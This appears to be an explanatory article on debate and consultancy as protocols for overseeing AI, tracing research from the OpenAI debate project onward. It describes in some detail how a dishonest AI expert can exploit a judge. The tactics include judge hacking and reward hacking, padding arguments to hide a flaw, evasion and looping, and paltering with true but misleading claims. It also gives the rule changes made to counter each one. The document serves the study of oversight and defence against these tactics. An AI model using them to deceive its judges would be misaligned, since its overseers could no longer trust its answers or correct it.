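# How a dishonest expert can exploit a judge's decision rule, and how oversight protocols defend against it

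## What is a judging procedure, and what does it mean to exploit one?

A judging procedure is a way of settling a question when the person who decides it could not answer it alone. Juries hear ballistics experts, and editors choose between referees whose statistics they cannot follow. AI training works the same way. People, or a weaker model in their place, rate what a stronger model produces, and training reinforces whatever was rated highly. Because the verdict is used in place of the truth, an expert can get a good verdict either by being right or by learning where the judge makes mistakes and taking advantage of them.

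In *Writeup*, a progress report on research at the AI company OpenAI in late 2019, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues illustrated the problem with a layperson who hires a physicist to answer physics questions and pays according to how good the answers look. The physicist earns nothing for hours of checking that the layperson cannot see, and may earn more for a smooth wrong answer than for a correct one full of awkward conditions, so the scheme rewards lazy and incorrect work. They argued that human ratings, used as a reward for an AI system with superhuman knowledge of physics, would fail in the same way, even if they work well for weaker systems.

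### Judges, experts and protocols

The *judge* is the person or weaker model that reads what the experts say and gives the verdict. An *expert* knows more about the question than the judge does, and is called a *debater* when two experts argue. An expert is *dishonest* when it defends an answer it knows to be worse. The *decision rule* turns what the judge has read into a verdict or a reward. The *protocol* consists of the decision rule and the rules for who speaks when and what the judge sees.

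In *consultancy*, a single expert argues to the judge unopposed. The name comes from *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023). In that paper, the judge sees two possible answers and questions one expert, whom the experimenters assign to defend the correct answer half the time and the incorrect one otherwise. This setup serves as a worst case of reinforcement learning from human feedback, the common method of training language models on human ratings. It can also make consultancy look weaker than it is, since half the experts must defend an answer they would not endorse. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) treats *open consultancy*, in which the expert picks its own side, as the cleaner comparison.

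In *debate*, two experts argue against each other before a judge, usually for rewards that sum to a constant, so that one gains what the other loses. Machine learning researchers also use the word for groups of models that discuss a question and then vote, but those groups have no judge, so the problems discussed here don't apply to them. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed debate as a way to train AI systems on questions too hard for people to judge directly. Their proposal rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie," though they regarded whether this is true in any given setting as an empirical question.

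### The verdict as a function

Write *q* for the question and *t* for the transcript, meaning the answer and everything the experts have said about it. The decision rule is then a function *D*, with *D*(*q*, *t*) = 1 if the verdict favours the expert's answer and 0 if it does not. An expert who receives one unit for a favourable verdict and nothing otherwise has an expected reward equal to the probability that *D* = 1. That probability breaks down as follows:

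P(favourable verdict) = P(right) + P(wrong but accepted) − P(right but rejected)

An expert can raise the left-hand side by being right more often, or by explaining right answers more clearly so that the judge rejects fewer of them. Both are desirable, but the expert gets the same reward for raising the middle term. The left-hand side is guaranteed to match the chance of being right only if the judge never errs. The two kinds of error might cancel by chance for one particular expert, but they would stop cancelling if the expert changed its behaviour. *Judge hacking* means gaining a better verdict through the judge's errors rather than through a better answer.

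Suppose the physicist expects the layperson to accept the correct answer with probability 0.70, because the explanation is hard to follow, and a slick wrong answer with probability 0.85. A physicist who wants to be paid will give the wrong answer. The layperson would do quite well on a random sample of physicists, most of whom are honest, but that doesn't help in this case.

Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) based a measure on this point in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*. They objected to scoring a protocol by how often the judge ends up right. Their example was OpenTrust, a protocol in which the expert picks an answer and the judge always believes it. Because current models mostly tell the truth, OpenTrust would score very well, though it involves no oversight. Their alternative, the *agent score difference*, is the logarithm of the probability the judge gives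 the true answer after hearing an expert argue for it, minus the logarithm of the probability the judge gives the false answer after hearing an expert argue for that. If the difference is positive, the expert does better by being honest, and if it is negative, by lying. Probabilities of 0.8 and 0.6 give a difference of about 0.29, while the physicist's 0.70 and 0.85 give about −0.19.

In their own trial, debate scored highest of the protocols they compared, and consultancy scored lower than a baseline in which the judge hears no expert. The trial used only 100 school mathematics questions and one judge model, GPT-4o-mini, so the ranking is suggestive at most. It does fit earlier experiments, reported in *Confirmation bias* (2025), in which judges agreed more often with stronger consultants and became less accurate as a result.

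In their formal model, Irving and colleagues replaced the human judge with a fixed, fast algorithm *H* that returns one bit. A single expert answering a question *q* wins if some statement *x* makes *H*(*q*, *x*) = 1. When *H* is a perfect checker, as with the solution to a sudoku, the judge can verify answers it could never have found. But if *H* accepts even one bad *x*, a dishonest expert can use it to win. In debate, the first expert needs an *x* such that *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*) = 1 for every reply *y* that the opponent could make, so a bad *x* that *H* would accept on its own no longer guarantees a win if some reply would make *H* reject it.

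### Goodhart's law and the strategic expert

Economists described this problem long before AI researchers did. In 1975, Charles Goodhart wrote about British monetary policy and observed that a statistical regularity tends to break down once someone uses it for control. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) quotes the popular version: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." In a judging procedure, the measure is the judge's verdict and the goal is a true answer.

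Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, separated four ways in which the link between a goal and its proxy can collapse:

- *Regressional*: the proxy equals the goal plus noise, so whoever selects for the proxy also selects for noise. The best-looking of a hundred honest answers is partly the luckiest.
- *Extremal*: the proxy tracks the goal over the ordinary range and fails outside it. A judge's habits may suit ordinary answers and go astray on very strange ones.
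- *Causal*: the proxy and the goal share a cause, and pushing on the proxy leaves the goal where it was. Informative answers tend to be long, but padding an answer does not inform anyone.
- *Adversarial*: another agent, with aims of its own, brings about the collapse.

An expert rewarded according to the verdict falls under the last heading, specifically what Manheim and Garrabrant call a cobra effect. The term comes from a story, possibly apocryphal, about colonial India, where a bounty on dead cobras led people to breed them. In a cobra effect, whoever offers the reward changes the agent's goal by adding the metric to it, and the agent then finds a way to move the metric that they had not considered. Manheim and Garrabrant use a separate term, adversarial misalignment, for an agent that already had different goals and exploits its knowledge of the metric to serve them.

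The forum post *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* objects that "adversarial" is too broad to be very useful, and that it refers to agents while the other variants refer to statistics. The objection is partly fair, since Manheim and Garrabrant themselves say that adversaries work through the other mechanisms. But an adversary also searches for ways to exploit those mechanisms, which makes a large difference for a judge.

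Suppose a judge wrongly accepts one flawed argument in twenty. If these errors occur at random each time the judge reads an argument, a dishonest expert can't exploit them, because every flawed argument has the same 5% chance of being accepted. But if the same arguments fool the judge every time, and the expert can predict which ones, the expert can choose an argument that will work. An expert who can think of fourteen unrelated flawed arguments has a 51% chance of having at least one that works. With fifty, the chance is 92%, even though the judge's error rate on flawed arguments picked at random is still 5%.

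Irving and colleagues saw a small version of this in their first experiment. Their judge was an image classifier trained to recognise handwritten digits from six pixels. When the pixels were chosen at random, it was right 59.4% of the time, and its mistakes were scattered across the digits. They then had two programs that could see the whole image take turns revealing pixels, one arguing for the true digit and the other for a false one. The honest program won 88.9% of the games, even against the most effective lie for each image, so debate helped a great deal. But the lies that still succeeded clustered on two digits, as it was particularly easy to pass off a 5 as an 8 or a 4 as a 9. This was probably because the players could reveal only non-zero pixels, so the honest one could not point to an empty spot where an 8 would have had ink.

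A training procedure that reinforces whatever the judge accepted will search for exploits even if the expert is not scheming. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) did not study deliberate exploitation because its models were too weak for it, but warned that later models might not be. Exploitation is now easy to produce, whether or not a model intends it. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained small models on school mathematics against fixed judges. The judges accepted more and more answers, while accuracy rose by at most 0.04 in any of the twelve pairings, although there was little room for improvement, since rewarding the larger model for correct answers added only 0.054. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) found that a stronger model, trained on harder problems without an opponent, earned rising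 rewards from its judge as its accuracy fell.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang call these two outcomes the weak and strong forms of Goodhart's law. In the weak form, optimising the measure further is useless for the goal, and in the strong form it does harm. They proved that the form depends on how the gap between measure and goal is distributed, with rare but very large gaps favouring the strong form. This suggests that a few severe blind spots in a judge may be worse than many small ones, and that the judge's average error is the wrong thing to worry about.

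### The OpenAI debate project

In 2019, Barnes, Christiano and their colleagues at OpenAI tried to find a protocol that a dishonest expert could not exploit. They used people as both the experts and the judges, reasoning that if laypeople cannot get honest answers from a human physicist, there is little hope of training a superhuman system on laypeople's verdicts.

The team took most of its questions from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that need careful thought and little calculation. In one, an ice cube with a large air bubble inside floats in water, and the question is whether the water level falls, stays the same or rises when the cube melts. It stays the same, because the cube displaces its own weight of water and melts into that same weight, and the air weighs almost nothing. A good question had to be one that attentive judges often got wrong and debaters reliably got right,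 and that no single argument could settle. Answering it also had to require understanding. The team had trouble with a puzzle about slinkies because videos showed the answer but nobody could explain it.

In each debate, one debater was assigned to defend the correct answer honestly and the other to defend a clearly worse answer. Irving and colleagues had earlier given the reason for assigning sides, even though nobody would do this with an AI system in use. If the honest side beats every liar, honesty is the best strategy, and a system trained to play well should arrive at it without being assigned a side.

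The team first planned to collect many verdicts from online workers and compare them with two baselines, the judges' accuracy before reading anything and their accuracy after reading a single explanation that might be right or wrong. They dropped this plan because even clever, motivated judges who spent about an hour on a debate and could question the debaters did not judge reliably. A modest statistical gain over a baseline also would not have shown that honesty had a systematic advantage. The new target, which was also much quicker to measure, was for judges to identify the correct answer more than 90% of the time, with at most ten minutes to read the debate and decide.

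From then on the work followed a loop:

1. Run debates and see whether the honest side wins.
2. If it wins reliably, try harder to break the protocol, with more debates, harder questions, outside attackers or a bounty.
3. If it loses, identify the problem and state it crisply, with examples or a theoretical description.
4. Design a rule that removes the problem without obviously creating another.
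5. Fit the rule into the protocol in a form that people can actually use, and start again.

Barnes told the podcast host Daniel Filan that this work was closer to fiddling, and that "experiments" was a slightly strong word for it. People played the game strategically, and the team changed the rules to favour honesty. The team worried as much about forced draws as about dishonest wins, because a protocol whose debates always end in draws is useless. Evasive answers defeated the early versions, and ambiguous wording defeated the next ones. When the work ended, the team still had no solution for arguments too large for either debater to check.

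The set-up became stricter over time. *Looking for adversarial collaborators to test our Debate protocol*, Barnes's call for volunteers to play the dishonest side, describes trained honest debaters and judges who had five minutes for the final round. Barnes and Christiano write in *Debate update* that they wanted those judges to be people who could think but did not know the subject, so a candidate had to answer all five critical-reasoning questions correctly and get at least one easy physics question wrong.

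Either outcome of the loop would have been informative. A protocol that survived the most devious strategies available could be used to train AI systems, and a dishonest strategy that no rule could stop would be a warning about those systems. The team did not think success with human debaters would be conclusive, since the same protocol might fail against superhuman ones.

### Completeness and soundness

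A target of 90% describes only the debates that somebody has run. Complexity theorists, who study what a weak verifier can learn from powerful but untrustworthy provers, ask for guarantees that cover every possible strategy. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) applies two such guarantees to debate. *Completeness* means that when a claim is true, an honest expert can win a favourable verdict with high probability, whatever the opponent does. *Soundness* means that when a claim is false, an honest opponent can keep the probability of acceptance low, whatever the claim's advocate does. The high probability need only be above one half, and the low one below it. If the judge's errors are random, repeating the debate and taking the majority verdict will widen the gap between the two probabilities. Repetition doesn't help when the judge has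 a fixed blind spot, because the same bad argument wins every time.

The phrase "whatever the advocate does" rules out judge hacking, and it is a demanding requirement. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also require that the honest side need only a reasonable amount of computation, even though its opponent may use an unlimited amount. This formalizes the hope that telling the truth is easier than lying. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026), which studies protocols with a single prover, gives a weaker guarantee in some of its results, with soundness only against dishonest provers whose computing time is limited.

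A sensible rule can still fail the test. Suppose the judge accepts any argument in which nobody has shown a flaw; the OpenAI debates relied on a similar rule. A dishonest expert has to defend a false claim, and its argument contains exactly one bad step. The opponent knows the conclusion is false but doesn't know which step is wrong, and has time to examine twenty. If the argument has ten steps, the opponent finds the flaw and wins. If it has a hundred, the opponent finds the flaw one time in five. If it has two thousand, the dishonest expert wins 99% of the time, even though the argument still contains a bad step. The dishonest expert therefore does best by making the argument as long as the protocol allows.

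If the judge instead accepts only what someone has checked in full, this trick fails and the procedure is sound again. But an honest expert whose true claim needs two thousand steps now always loses, so the procedure is no longer complete.

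## Should the judge report a belief or follow a fixed rule?

Accepting any argument without a known flaw is a fixed rule, and so is accepting only what someone has checked. A more natural instruction is to read the debate and choose the answer that seems more likely to be true. Abram Demski (2020), in *How should AI debate be judged?*, called this the ideal way to judge but argued that it works badly. A judge's instructions must make truthful play an *equilibrium*, a state in which neither debater gains by changing its strategy alone. They must also reward improvement earlier in training, when both debaters are still bad, and people must be able to follow them in both situations.

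### Adding up a long list

In Demski's example, a judge who can add only two numbers at a time wants the total of a long list. Suppose the list is 3, 9, 4, 7, 6, 2, 8, 5, which adds up to 44, and a dishonest debater claims 46. The debater must then give totals for the two halves that add up to 46, so at least one of them is wrong. Suppose it gives 23 for the first four numbers, which is right, and 23 for the last four, which is two too many. The opponent disputes the second half, so the dishonest debater has to split it again, into 8 for the first pair and 15 for the second. The judge adds the last pair, 8 and 5, and gets 13 instead of the claimed 15. A list of 1,024 numbers takes only nine splits to reach a pair.

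Early in training, however, the debaters' subtotals and accusations are mostly guesses. A judge who reports an honest belief has only unreliable numbers and one verified sum, which is too little to work out the total. If totals are right 2% of the time at this stage, a judge who catches one debater in an error still gives the other's total about a 2% chance of being right. Splitting the list therefore earns a debater almost nothing, so debaters have little reason to learn to do it. This half of the argument is weaker if the judge has to name a winner, because even slight evidence can decide a forced choice.

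Late in training, the judge can trust the first debater too much. By then the first debater nearly always gives the right total, so the second, who has to give a different one, is nearly always wrong. Suppose the judge knows that first answers are right 99% of the time, and the second debater raises an objection that is twenty times as likely to come up when the first answer is false as when it is true. The odds for the first answer fall from 99 to 1 to about 5 to 1, and the judge still believes it with 83% confidence. The first debater could give a false total and win, so its incentive to be honest weakens as honest answers become more common.

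School debating uses a fixed rule instead, under which a statement stands unless somebody refutes it, and a refutation stands unless somebody refutes that. Debaters now always gain by catching an error, but the last speaker can make any claim, even that the first four numbers add up to 25, and it will stand. If the debaters know how long the debate will last, earlier turns have the same problem, since when only one reply remains, a debater can make any claim that takes two replies to refute. Demski suggested ending the debate at random, with the same chance after every turn, so that all statements face the same expected scrutiny. *Suggestions for improving debate protocols in AI safety*, a forum post from May 2026, draws on the rules of competitive debate for ways to counter gaming by models.

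Demski also tried a compromise, in which the first debater to say something the judge can recognise as false loses, and the judge reports an honest belief if nobody does. The idea came from a remark by Irving and colleagues about a debate over where to go on holiday. If Alice proposes Alaska, Bob answers with Bali and Alice switches to Hawaii, she has abandoned her answer and should lose. When the debate is about the total of the list, the compromise rewards debaters for refusing to explain, because breaking down the total only gives the opponent more statements to attack. In Demski's parody, the first debater says the total is 92 and refuses to explain. The second says it is 91, made up of 50 and 41, and the first calls this a lie, again without explaining. The judge can't verify either total and sides with the first debater, because first debaters are usually honest.

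### Christiano's answer

Christiano replied to Demski the next day with a rule defined backward from the end of the debate. When no rounds are left, the judge makes a best guess from what the debaters have said. When *N* + 1 rounds are left and neither debater challenges a statement, the judge assumes that the debaters could have defended every statement in a debate of *N* rounds. If a debater does challenge a statement, the debate continues on that statement alone. Under the OpenAI rules of late 2019, whoever won this smaller debate won the whole debate.

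With no rounds left, the judge can trust a total for two numbers by doing the addition. With one round left, the judge can also trust an unchallenged total for four numbers, because an opponent could have exposed a false one by disputing a pair. Each further round doubles the length of the list, so nine rounds cover 1,024 numbers. The judge never checks most of these sums, and trusts them only because the opponent could have exposed an error but didn't.

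Under this rule, a debater no longer gains by refusing to explain. An unexplained 92 is no more reasonable than an unexplained 91, so a debater who supports its total with pieces that go unchallenged will win. Those pieces may be false at first, but the opponent can then learn to challenge them. Demski also worried about circular arguments whose loop is longer than the debate, and about chains of justification that never end. Christiano answered that when time runs out, the judge should accept only what is self-evident and remain unsure of the rest. The judge then also stays unsure of anything that depends on those uncertain claims, including the conclusion of a chain that never reaches anything self-evident.

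Christiano admitted that the assumption about unchallenged statements is false early in training. Even later, when a statement goes unchallenged, the judge can infer only that neither debater expects to gain much from challenging it. He called what to infer when two conflicting answers can both survive *N* rounds "basically the open research question." He also expected belief and rule to converge, because if debate works, the better answer always wins, and a judge who knows this will believe the winner. But this argument assumes that debate works, so it can't help prove that it does. His answer therefore addresses the dilemma better for late training than for early training, when nobody yet has grounds to trust an unchallenged claim.

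Vanessa Kosoy defended the honest judge in the same thread. Kosoy suggested that designers could get past the early stage by first training the system on human debates, or by letting it observe people until it can predict their verdicts. The late problem arises because the judge knows in advance who is probably right, so Kosoy proposed yes-or-no questions with assigned sides. Demski agreed that this would make the problem much easier, but pointed out that the best answer to a hard question is often "it depends" or "both are wrong," so debaters limited to yes or no would end up arguing about what the question means.

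For open questions, Kosoy suggested setting each debater's reward to the probability the judge gives its answer minus the probability the judge gives the opponent's. (Rewarding debaters for probabilities they state themselves requires proper scoring rules, which have their own problems.) Kosoy then noticed that a judge who has seen many good answers may stop examining them, and proposed using four systems. Two give answers, and a coin toss hidden from the judge makes one of them the proponent, which gets a higher reward when the judge believes its answer. The other gets a higher reward when the judge disbelieves the proponent's answer. The remaining two systems argue about the answers without knowing the result of the toss, so they can't reveal which answer came from the proponent.

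Vojtěch Kovařík and Rohin Shah preferred to make the game symmetrical. Kovařík suggested having both debaters answer at once, or at least letting the second get a draw by repeating the first's answer. Demski objected that two copies of one network will often give the same answer, good or bad, which leaves nothing to debate. Shah replied that the designers could sample new answers until the two differ, or reward the debaters for variety at first and phase the reward out. Demski agreed that some version of this would probably work.

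A judge's honest opinion can also depend on things other than whether a debater answered the question. *Optimal play in human-judged Debate usually won’t answer your question* points out that people approve of many things besides the solution to the task they set, so a debater seeking approval may do best by offering something else. Anthropic (2023) described a way to avoid writing the whole rule in advance. Its researchers planned to train the judge extensively on questions whose answers they knew, and to have it weigh the entire argument rather than a single disputed point. They expected this to make debate less brittle, but also expected that some questions would take a lot of resources to resolve, or even be impossible to resolve.

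### Assuming that one debater is honest

Barnes and colleagues told their judges to assume that at least one debater is perfectly honest and never misleads. A debater caught in a lie therefore loses, however strong the rest of its case looks, and the judge can treat whatever both debaters accept as true. This makes the judge's work easier, because detecting a lie is often simpler than weighing two long arguments about unfamiliar physics.

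The assumption is often false, but this need not matter for optimal play. Suppose both debaters have the same options, and write *W*(*s*, *s*′) for the chance that strategy *s* beats strategy *s*′. Suppose also that the honest strategy *h* beats every dishonest strategy *d* more often than not:

*W*(*h*, *d*) > ½ for every *d*

In a symmetric game where one debater's gain is the other's loss, an optimal strategy wins at least half the time against any opponent. Every dishonest strategy wins less than half the time against *h*, so *h* is optimal and no dishonest strategy is. This argument doesn't use *W*(*d*, *d*′), the term for two liars meeting, so the judge can treat two liars in any way without changing which strategy is best.

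Training, however, may well begin with two dishonest debaters. Suppose one lies in every statement and the other in one statement out of ten, and the judge catches both. The instructions do not cover this case. If the judge picks the winner by coin toss, a debater gains nothing by lying less until it stops lying altogether. Barnes and colleagues worried that honest strategies might be difficult to learn without a gradient, meaning small rewards for small improvements.

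A commenter on their report thought there would be a gradient after all, because the debater who lies more blatantly tends to get caught first. If the judge catches one debater lying in 30% of rounds and the other in 10%, and the debate ends as soon as the judge catches exactly one of them, the more honest debater wins 79% of the time. But this requires the judge to punish lies that barely affect the answer, and a debater about to be caught will say that the disputed point is irrelevant. Early training remains a recognised gap. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, published in 2025 by the UK government's AI Security Institute, lists "exploration guarantees" among the things debate still needs, meaning some assurance that training will find good strategies.

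Demski did not want judges to pretend that debaters are honest when they usually are not. In a later post, *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*, he therefore limited his case for debate to claims that a single reply can defeat if they are false. This includes claims about the length of a proposed route between cities, since an opponent can point to the leg with the wrong distance, but not claims about the total of a long list. One commenter replied that such a judge would be of little use on larger questions, because a few false claims are enough to spoil a big argument. The commenter also saw no conflict between assuming one debater is honest and distrusting answers by default. A judge faced with two answers doesn't know which to trust, but can trust an answer that the opponent has declined to dispute.

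### What a concession tells the judge

Under the OpenAI rules, each debater may object to parts of the other's argument, and the other then concedes or challenges each objection. If nobody challenges anything, the judge decides at once. Barnes and colleagues told the judge to assume then that each conceded objection would more likely than not have succeeded in a debate and that there were no other obvious objections, though they were "pretty sure" this was wrong.

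Consider a dishonest debater with a 10% chance of winning. If the opponent challenges an objection, the rest of the debate is about that objection and its winner takes everything. The dishonest debater therefore gains by raising any objection with more than a 10% chance of success, even one that it expects to lose. Now let *v* be the chance that the objection would succeed if debated, and let *c* be the honest debater's chance of winning the whole debate after conceding it. The honest debater should challenge only if

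1 − *v* > *c*

Suppose *v* is 15%. If the judge gives concessions little weight, so that *c* is 88%, the honest debater does better to concede than to challenge an objection that has an 85% chance of failing. The conceded objection would probably have failed, so the instruction to assume it would have succeeded is wrong. If the judge instead counts concessions heavily against the debater, so that *c* is 40%, the honest debater concedes only objections with at least a 60% chance of success, and the instruction is right. The judge can rely on the instruction for every conceded objection only if *c* is 50% or less.

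The reasoning is circular because the judge's inference from a concession depends on when debaters concede, which depends on *c*, and the judge's inference sets *c*. A consistent pair of policies might exist, but the team had not found one they could give judges as an instruction. In the thread with Demski, Christiano described a revised rule that returns to the original debate after settling the disputed point, so that an untenable claim would eventually count against the debater who made it. This weakens the incentive to make the whole debate depend on one objection, though the judge still has to decide what a concession means.

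### Scores that make conceding pay

If the judge gives only a single verdict at the end, a losing debater has no reason to concede, since another false reply can only help. *Debate Minus Factored Cognition* proposes a running score instead. After each turn, the judge considers only the new contribution, assuming that nobody will defeat it. A debater who seems to have defeated the previous argument gets one point, and the opponent loses two. A debater who concedes or says something unconvincing gets nothing.

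In Demski's illustration, someone finds $100 and asks what to do with it. The first debater suggests buying a kitten. The second objects that the person might have to move somewhere that bans pets, recommends doughnuts for the office, and convinces the judge. The first replies that a friend would take the kitten and that the colleagues are too health-conscious for doughnuts, which also convinces the judge. The second then concedes. Each debater has won one point and lost two, so both finish with −1. The second could have tried a misleading reply instead, but would have lost another two points if the first had honestly refuted it.

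The size of the penalty matters because the debate might end before anyone can answer. Let *p* be the chance that it ends after a given turn, and suppose that the opponent refutes every lie if it gets another turn. A convincing lie then has the expected score

1 − 2(1 − *p*) = 2*p* − 1

This is negative when *p* is below one half. With a penalty of only one point, as in a zero-sum game, the expected score would be 1 − (1 − *p*) = *p*, and lying would always score higher than conceding.

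Kovařík (2020) had argued in *AI Unsafety via Non-Zero-Sum Debate* that debate must stay zero-sum. Suppose a debater sees a fatal flaw that is hard to explain. Pointing it out would raise the debater's chance of winning by 5% but carry a 10% risk of confusing the judge. If a confused judge declares a draw, the debater should speak up, but if both sides lose, it may do better to keep quiet. More generally, debaters who share an interest in the total reward may hold back from criticizing each other. Demski accepted that his own game has this weakness away from the honest equilibrium. A debater who expects misleading replies will concede early to avoid losing two points at a time, even when it could have exposed a lie.

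Shah added in the comments that the first debater can open with a lie, and the second will concede if it fears that a false rejoinder will defeat its honest objection. A zero-sum debate would have given the second debater a reason to object. Shah also argued that Demski's scoring solved no real problem. If some honest arguments have no convincing rebuttal, honesty is already an equilibrium of the zero-sum game. If every argument, honest or not, has one, then nothing in the game distinguishes honesty from dishonesty, and no scoring rule based on the judge's opinion can make honesty the only equilibrium. Demski conceded the point and added a note to the post saying that it gives little reason to prefer non-zero-sum scores. His case then rested on the hope that misleading rebuttals are harder to find in training than honest ones, but if they are, ordinary debate benefits too.

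### A judge who updates on revealed features

In *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019), Kovařík and Carey worked out mathematically what happens when the judge does report a belief. In their model, called *feature debate*, the world is a list of features *w*₁, *w*₂, …, each a number between 0 and 1, and the question asks for some function *f*(*w*), also between 0 and 1. Both debaters see the whole world and give answers *a*₁ and *a*₂. They then take turns revealing features, *N* each. They can't lie about a feature, since the judge could check it. The judge starts with accurate probabilities for all possible worlds, updates on what the debaters reveal, and ends with an expected value *f̂*. The first debater's reward is

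|*f̂* − *a*₂| − |*f̂* − *a*₁|

and the second's is the negative of this, so each wants the final belief to lie close to its own answer. The judge makes one mistake, which is to treat the revealed features as though nobody had selected them. A judge who tried to allow for the selection would meet the same circularity as with concessions, since the meaning of a revealed feature would depend on how debaters choose what to reveal.

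If the answer depends on at most *N* features, either debater can reveal all of them without help, and every optimal answer is true. With one more feature, debate can fail completely. Suppose each debater has ten turns, and the true answer is 1 only if eleven features all equal exactly 1, which they do. The honest debater can reveal ten of them, but the judge considers it vanishingly unlikely that the eleventh also equals exactly 1, so the judge's belief stays at 0. The opponent wins by revealing irrelevant features. Kovařík and Carey call such a question unfair because one side needs a longer argument than the other.

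A judge who reports an honest belief can still favour whoever speaks last, because some debates stay unsettled until the end. Suppose each of eleven features is 0 or 1, with a 1% chance of being 1, and the question is whether the number of ones is odd. If all eleven are ones, the judge's belief that the number is odd starts at 10%, rises to 91% when the first feature is revealed, and falls to 8% after the second. It keeps swinging this way, each time towards the debater who just spoke. A dishonest debater can also stall by revealing an unlikely problem that the honest debater can answer only by revealing an equally unlikely fix. In a harsher version, the honest debater needs several turns to explain away one such problem.

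Kovařík and Carey used the advantage of speaking last, which other researchers have since seen in trained models, as a warning sign. Suppose both debaters argue optimally, and swapping the order in which they speak changes the judge's final belief by δ. Any answer between the two final beliefs is then optimal to give, so whatever the truth is, some optimal answer misses it by at least δ/2. If swapping the order changes the debaters' rewards a lot, the debate is probably far from tracking the truth.

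A debate can pass this test and still lead the judge to the wrong answer. When features are independent pieces of evidence about a yes-or-no question, their strengths add up in log-odds, each debater reveals its strongest pieces, and the order makes no difference. Suppose the judge starts undecided, the true side has ten pieces of strength 1, and the false side has two of strength 2. With two turns each, the false side leads 4 to 2, and the judge gives the true side a 12% chance of being right. With four turns each, the sides are tied. The judge hears all the evidence only with ten turns each, and then gives the true side its proper probability, 99.8%.

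## How can an expert mislead with vague or individually true claims?

In feature debate, every statement is precise and the judge can check it. The debaters at OpenAI argued about physics in ordinary English, which let the dishonest side win without saying anything the judge could recognise as false. Barnes and Christiano later listed the tricks that made this possible, each with the rule the team had adopted against it. Some of those rules made another trick possible.

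### Evading the question

In the earliest debates, the debaters took turns writing up to 350 characters of free text. The dishonest debater could ignore a question, pretend to misunderstand it or complain that it was too vague to answer. In a debate about a floating iceberg, the honest debater asked whether the water level would stay the same if the ice had frozen unevenly, so that its density varied. The dishonest debater asked what "varying" meant, then asked a new question to take control of the discussion. Judges found it hard to remember which questions were still unanswered. According to Barnes and colleagues, the two sides often just repeated the most compelling part of their case in slightly different words.

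A lone expert can do the same with even less resistance. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that many of the judges' errors in the 2023 human consultancies arose because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence.

A more attentive judge would not solve the problem. Barnes told Filan to imagine listening to two physicists who each say that the other has made a mistake. A layperson cannot tell from the exchange which accusation to pursue, however closely they read it. The physicists know, so the rules should use their knowledge.

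The team therefore replaced free text with structured rounds and *recursion*. Each side first supports its position with two to four short claims, in at most 250 characters. Objections follow, and the debate then recurses by continuing on only one disputed objection. A debater now gains little by being evasive, because the last round decides the whole debate and should be about something small and specific.

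### Looping

Suppose the rules pick one of the two debaters at random each round to choose which objection to pursue. A dishonest debater can return to the same question whenever it is picked, and the debate may never reach anything the judge can understand. If the honest debater needs five choices in a row to reach a checkable claim, and each return sends the debate back to the start, the debate lasts 62 rounds on average. If the honest debater needs ten in a row, the average is 2,046 rounds.

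Barnes and Christiano's solution was to make debaters give up a small part of their score to decide where the debate goes next. At the end of each round, both debaters say whether they will do so. If neither will, the debate ends. If only one will, that debater chooses, and if both will, one of them is picked at random to choose. An honest debater who knows where the mistake is can give up score several times, expose the mistake and regain the lost score by winning. A dishonest debater facing a sound argument has no mistake to find, so it never regains what it gave up.

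The payment has to be the right size, though. Suppose a win is worth 1, a draw ½ and a loss nothing, and each choice requires a payment of 0.02. An honest debater who needs ten choices to win keeps 0.80. But a dishonest debater who would otherwise lose can make up to 24 choices and still gain if they bring about a draw. Raising the payment to 0.10 would reduce that limit to four, but the honest debater's ten choices would then use up the full value of the win. Payments therefore work best when the path to the error is short, or when a draw earns a debater very little.

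In the comments on *Suggestions for improving debate protocols in AI safety*, a former competitive debater proposed using the same payments to counter models that save their best criticism for the last turn. The other side could pay for one more round to answer that criticism.

### True claims with a false implication

A dishonest debater can also exploit recursion by making only true claims that together suggest something false. The honest debater then loses by disputing any one of them. This is called *paltering*. *JANUS* (2026), which evaluates how language models distort facts to serve a goal, builds on 2017 work by Rogers and colleagues on how people palter.

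*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an AI assistant that praises an investment fund's strong past returns and leaves out its high risks. Suppose two debaters argue about whether this fund suits someone about to retire. The dishonest debater says that the fund has had strong returns, that it is licensed and that many retired people hold it. All three claims are true, so the honest debater can't win by disputing any of them. The fault is in the argument as a whole, which leaves out the risk.

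Barnes and Christiano therefore added a standing question to every argument: given everything the debaters have said this round, which answer is better? A bad argument must either contain a bad claim or draw a conclusion its claims don't support. The standing question lets the honest debater recurse into the second kind of fault as well as the first, and use the next round to explain why returns are a poor guide without the risks.

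In physics debates, a dishonest debater would similarly break the problem down in the wrong way, then make true claims that led to the wrong answer within that breakdown. The honest debater seemed to do worse when they spent the debate attacking the breakdown than when they presented their own argument. The structured rules therefore required both debaters to present their own arguments at the same time, before either attacked the other's.

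Liang and colleagues found that training on human approval made models palter more often, and that the paltering did more harm to users' decisions. They also studied *weasel words*, vague qualifiers such as "many experts say," which were the most common device they found in political answers. A rule banning such language would be hard to apply. When they asked people to label texts for these faults, the labelers agreed only slightly more than they would by chance, with scores between 0.03 and 0.18 on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement.

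Model judges are vulnerable too. In *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel*, Hu, He and colleagues (2026) arranged true fragments of news into sequences that suggested a rumour without stating it. Most models accepted most of the rumours. In one case, a count of 13 people appeared among reports about a siege, and a model concluded that there were 13 hostages. Majority voting among several models did not solve the problem, but checking whether any fragment directly supported the conclusion improved their decisions. That check resembles the standing question, though it has no opponent to argue the point. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) point out in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* that debaters who lead the judge to the right verdict can still choose which true claims to present and how to frame them.

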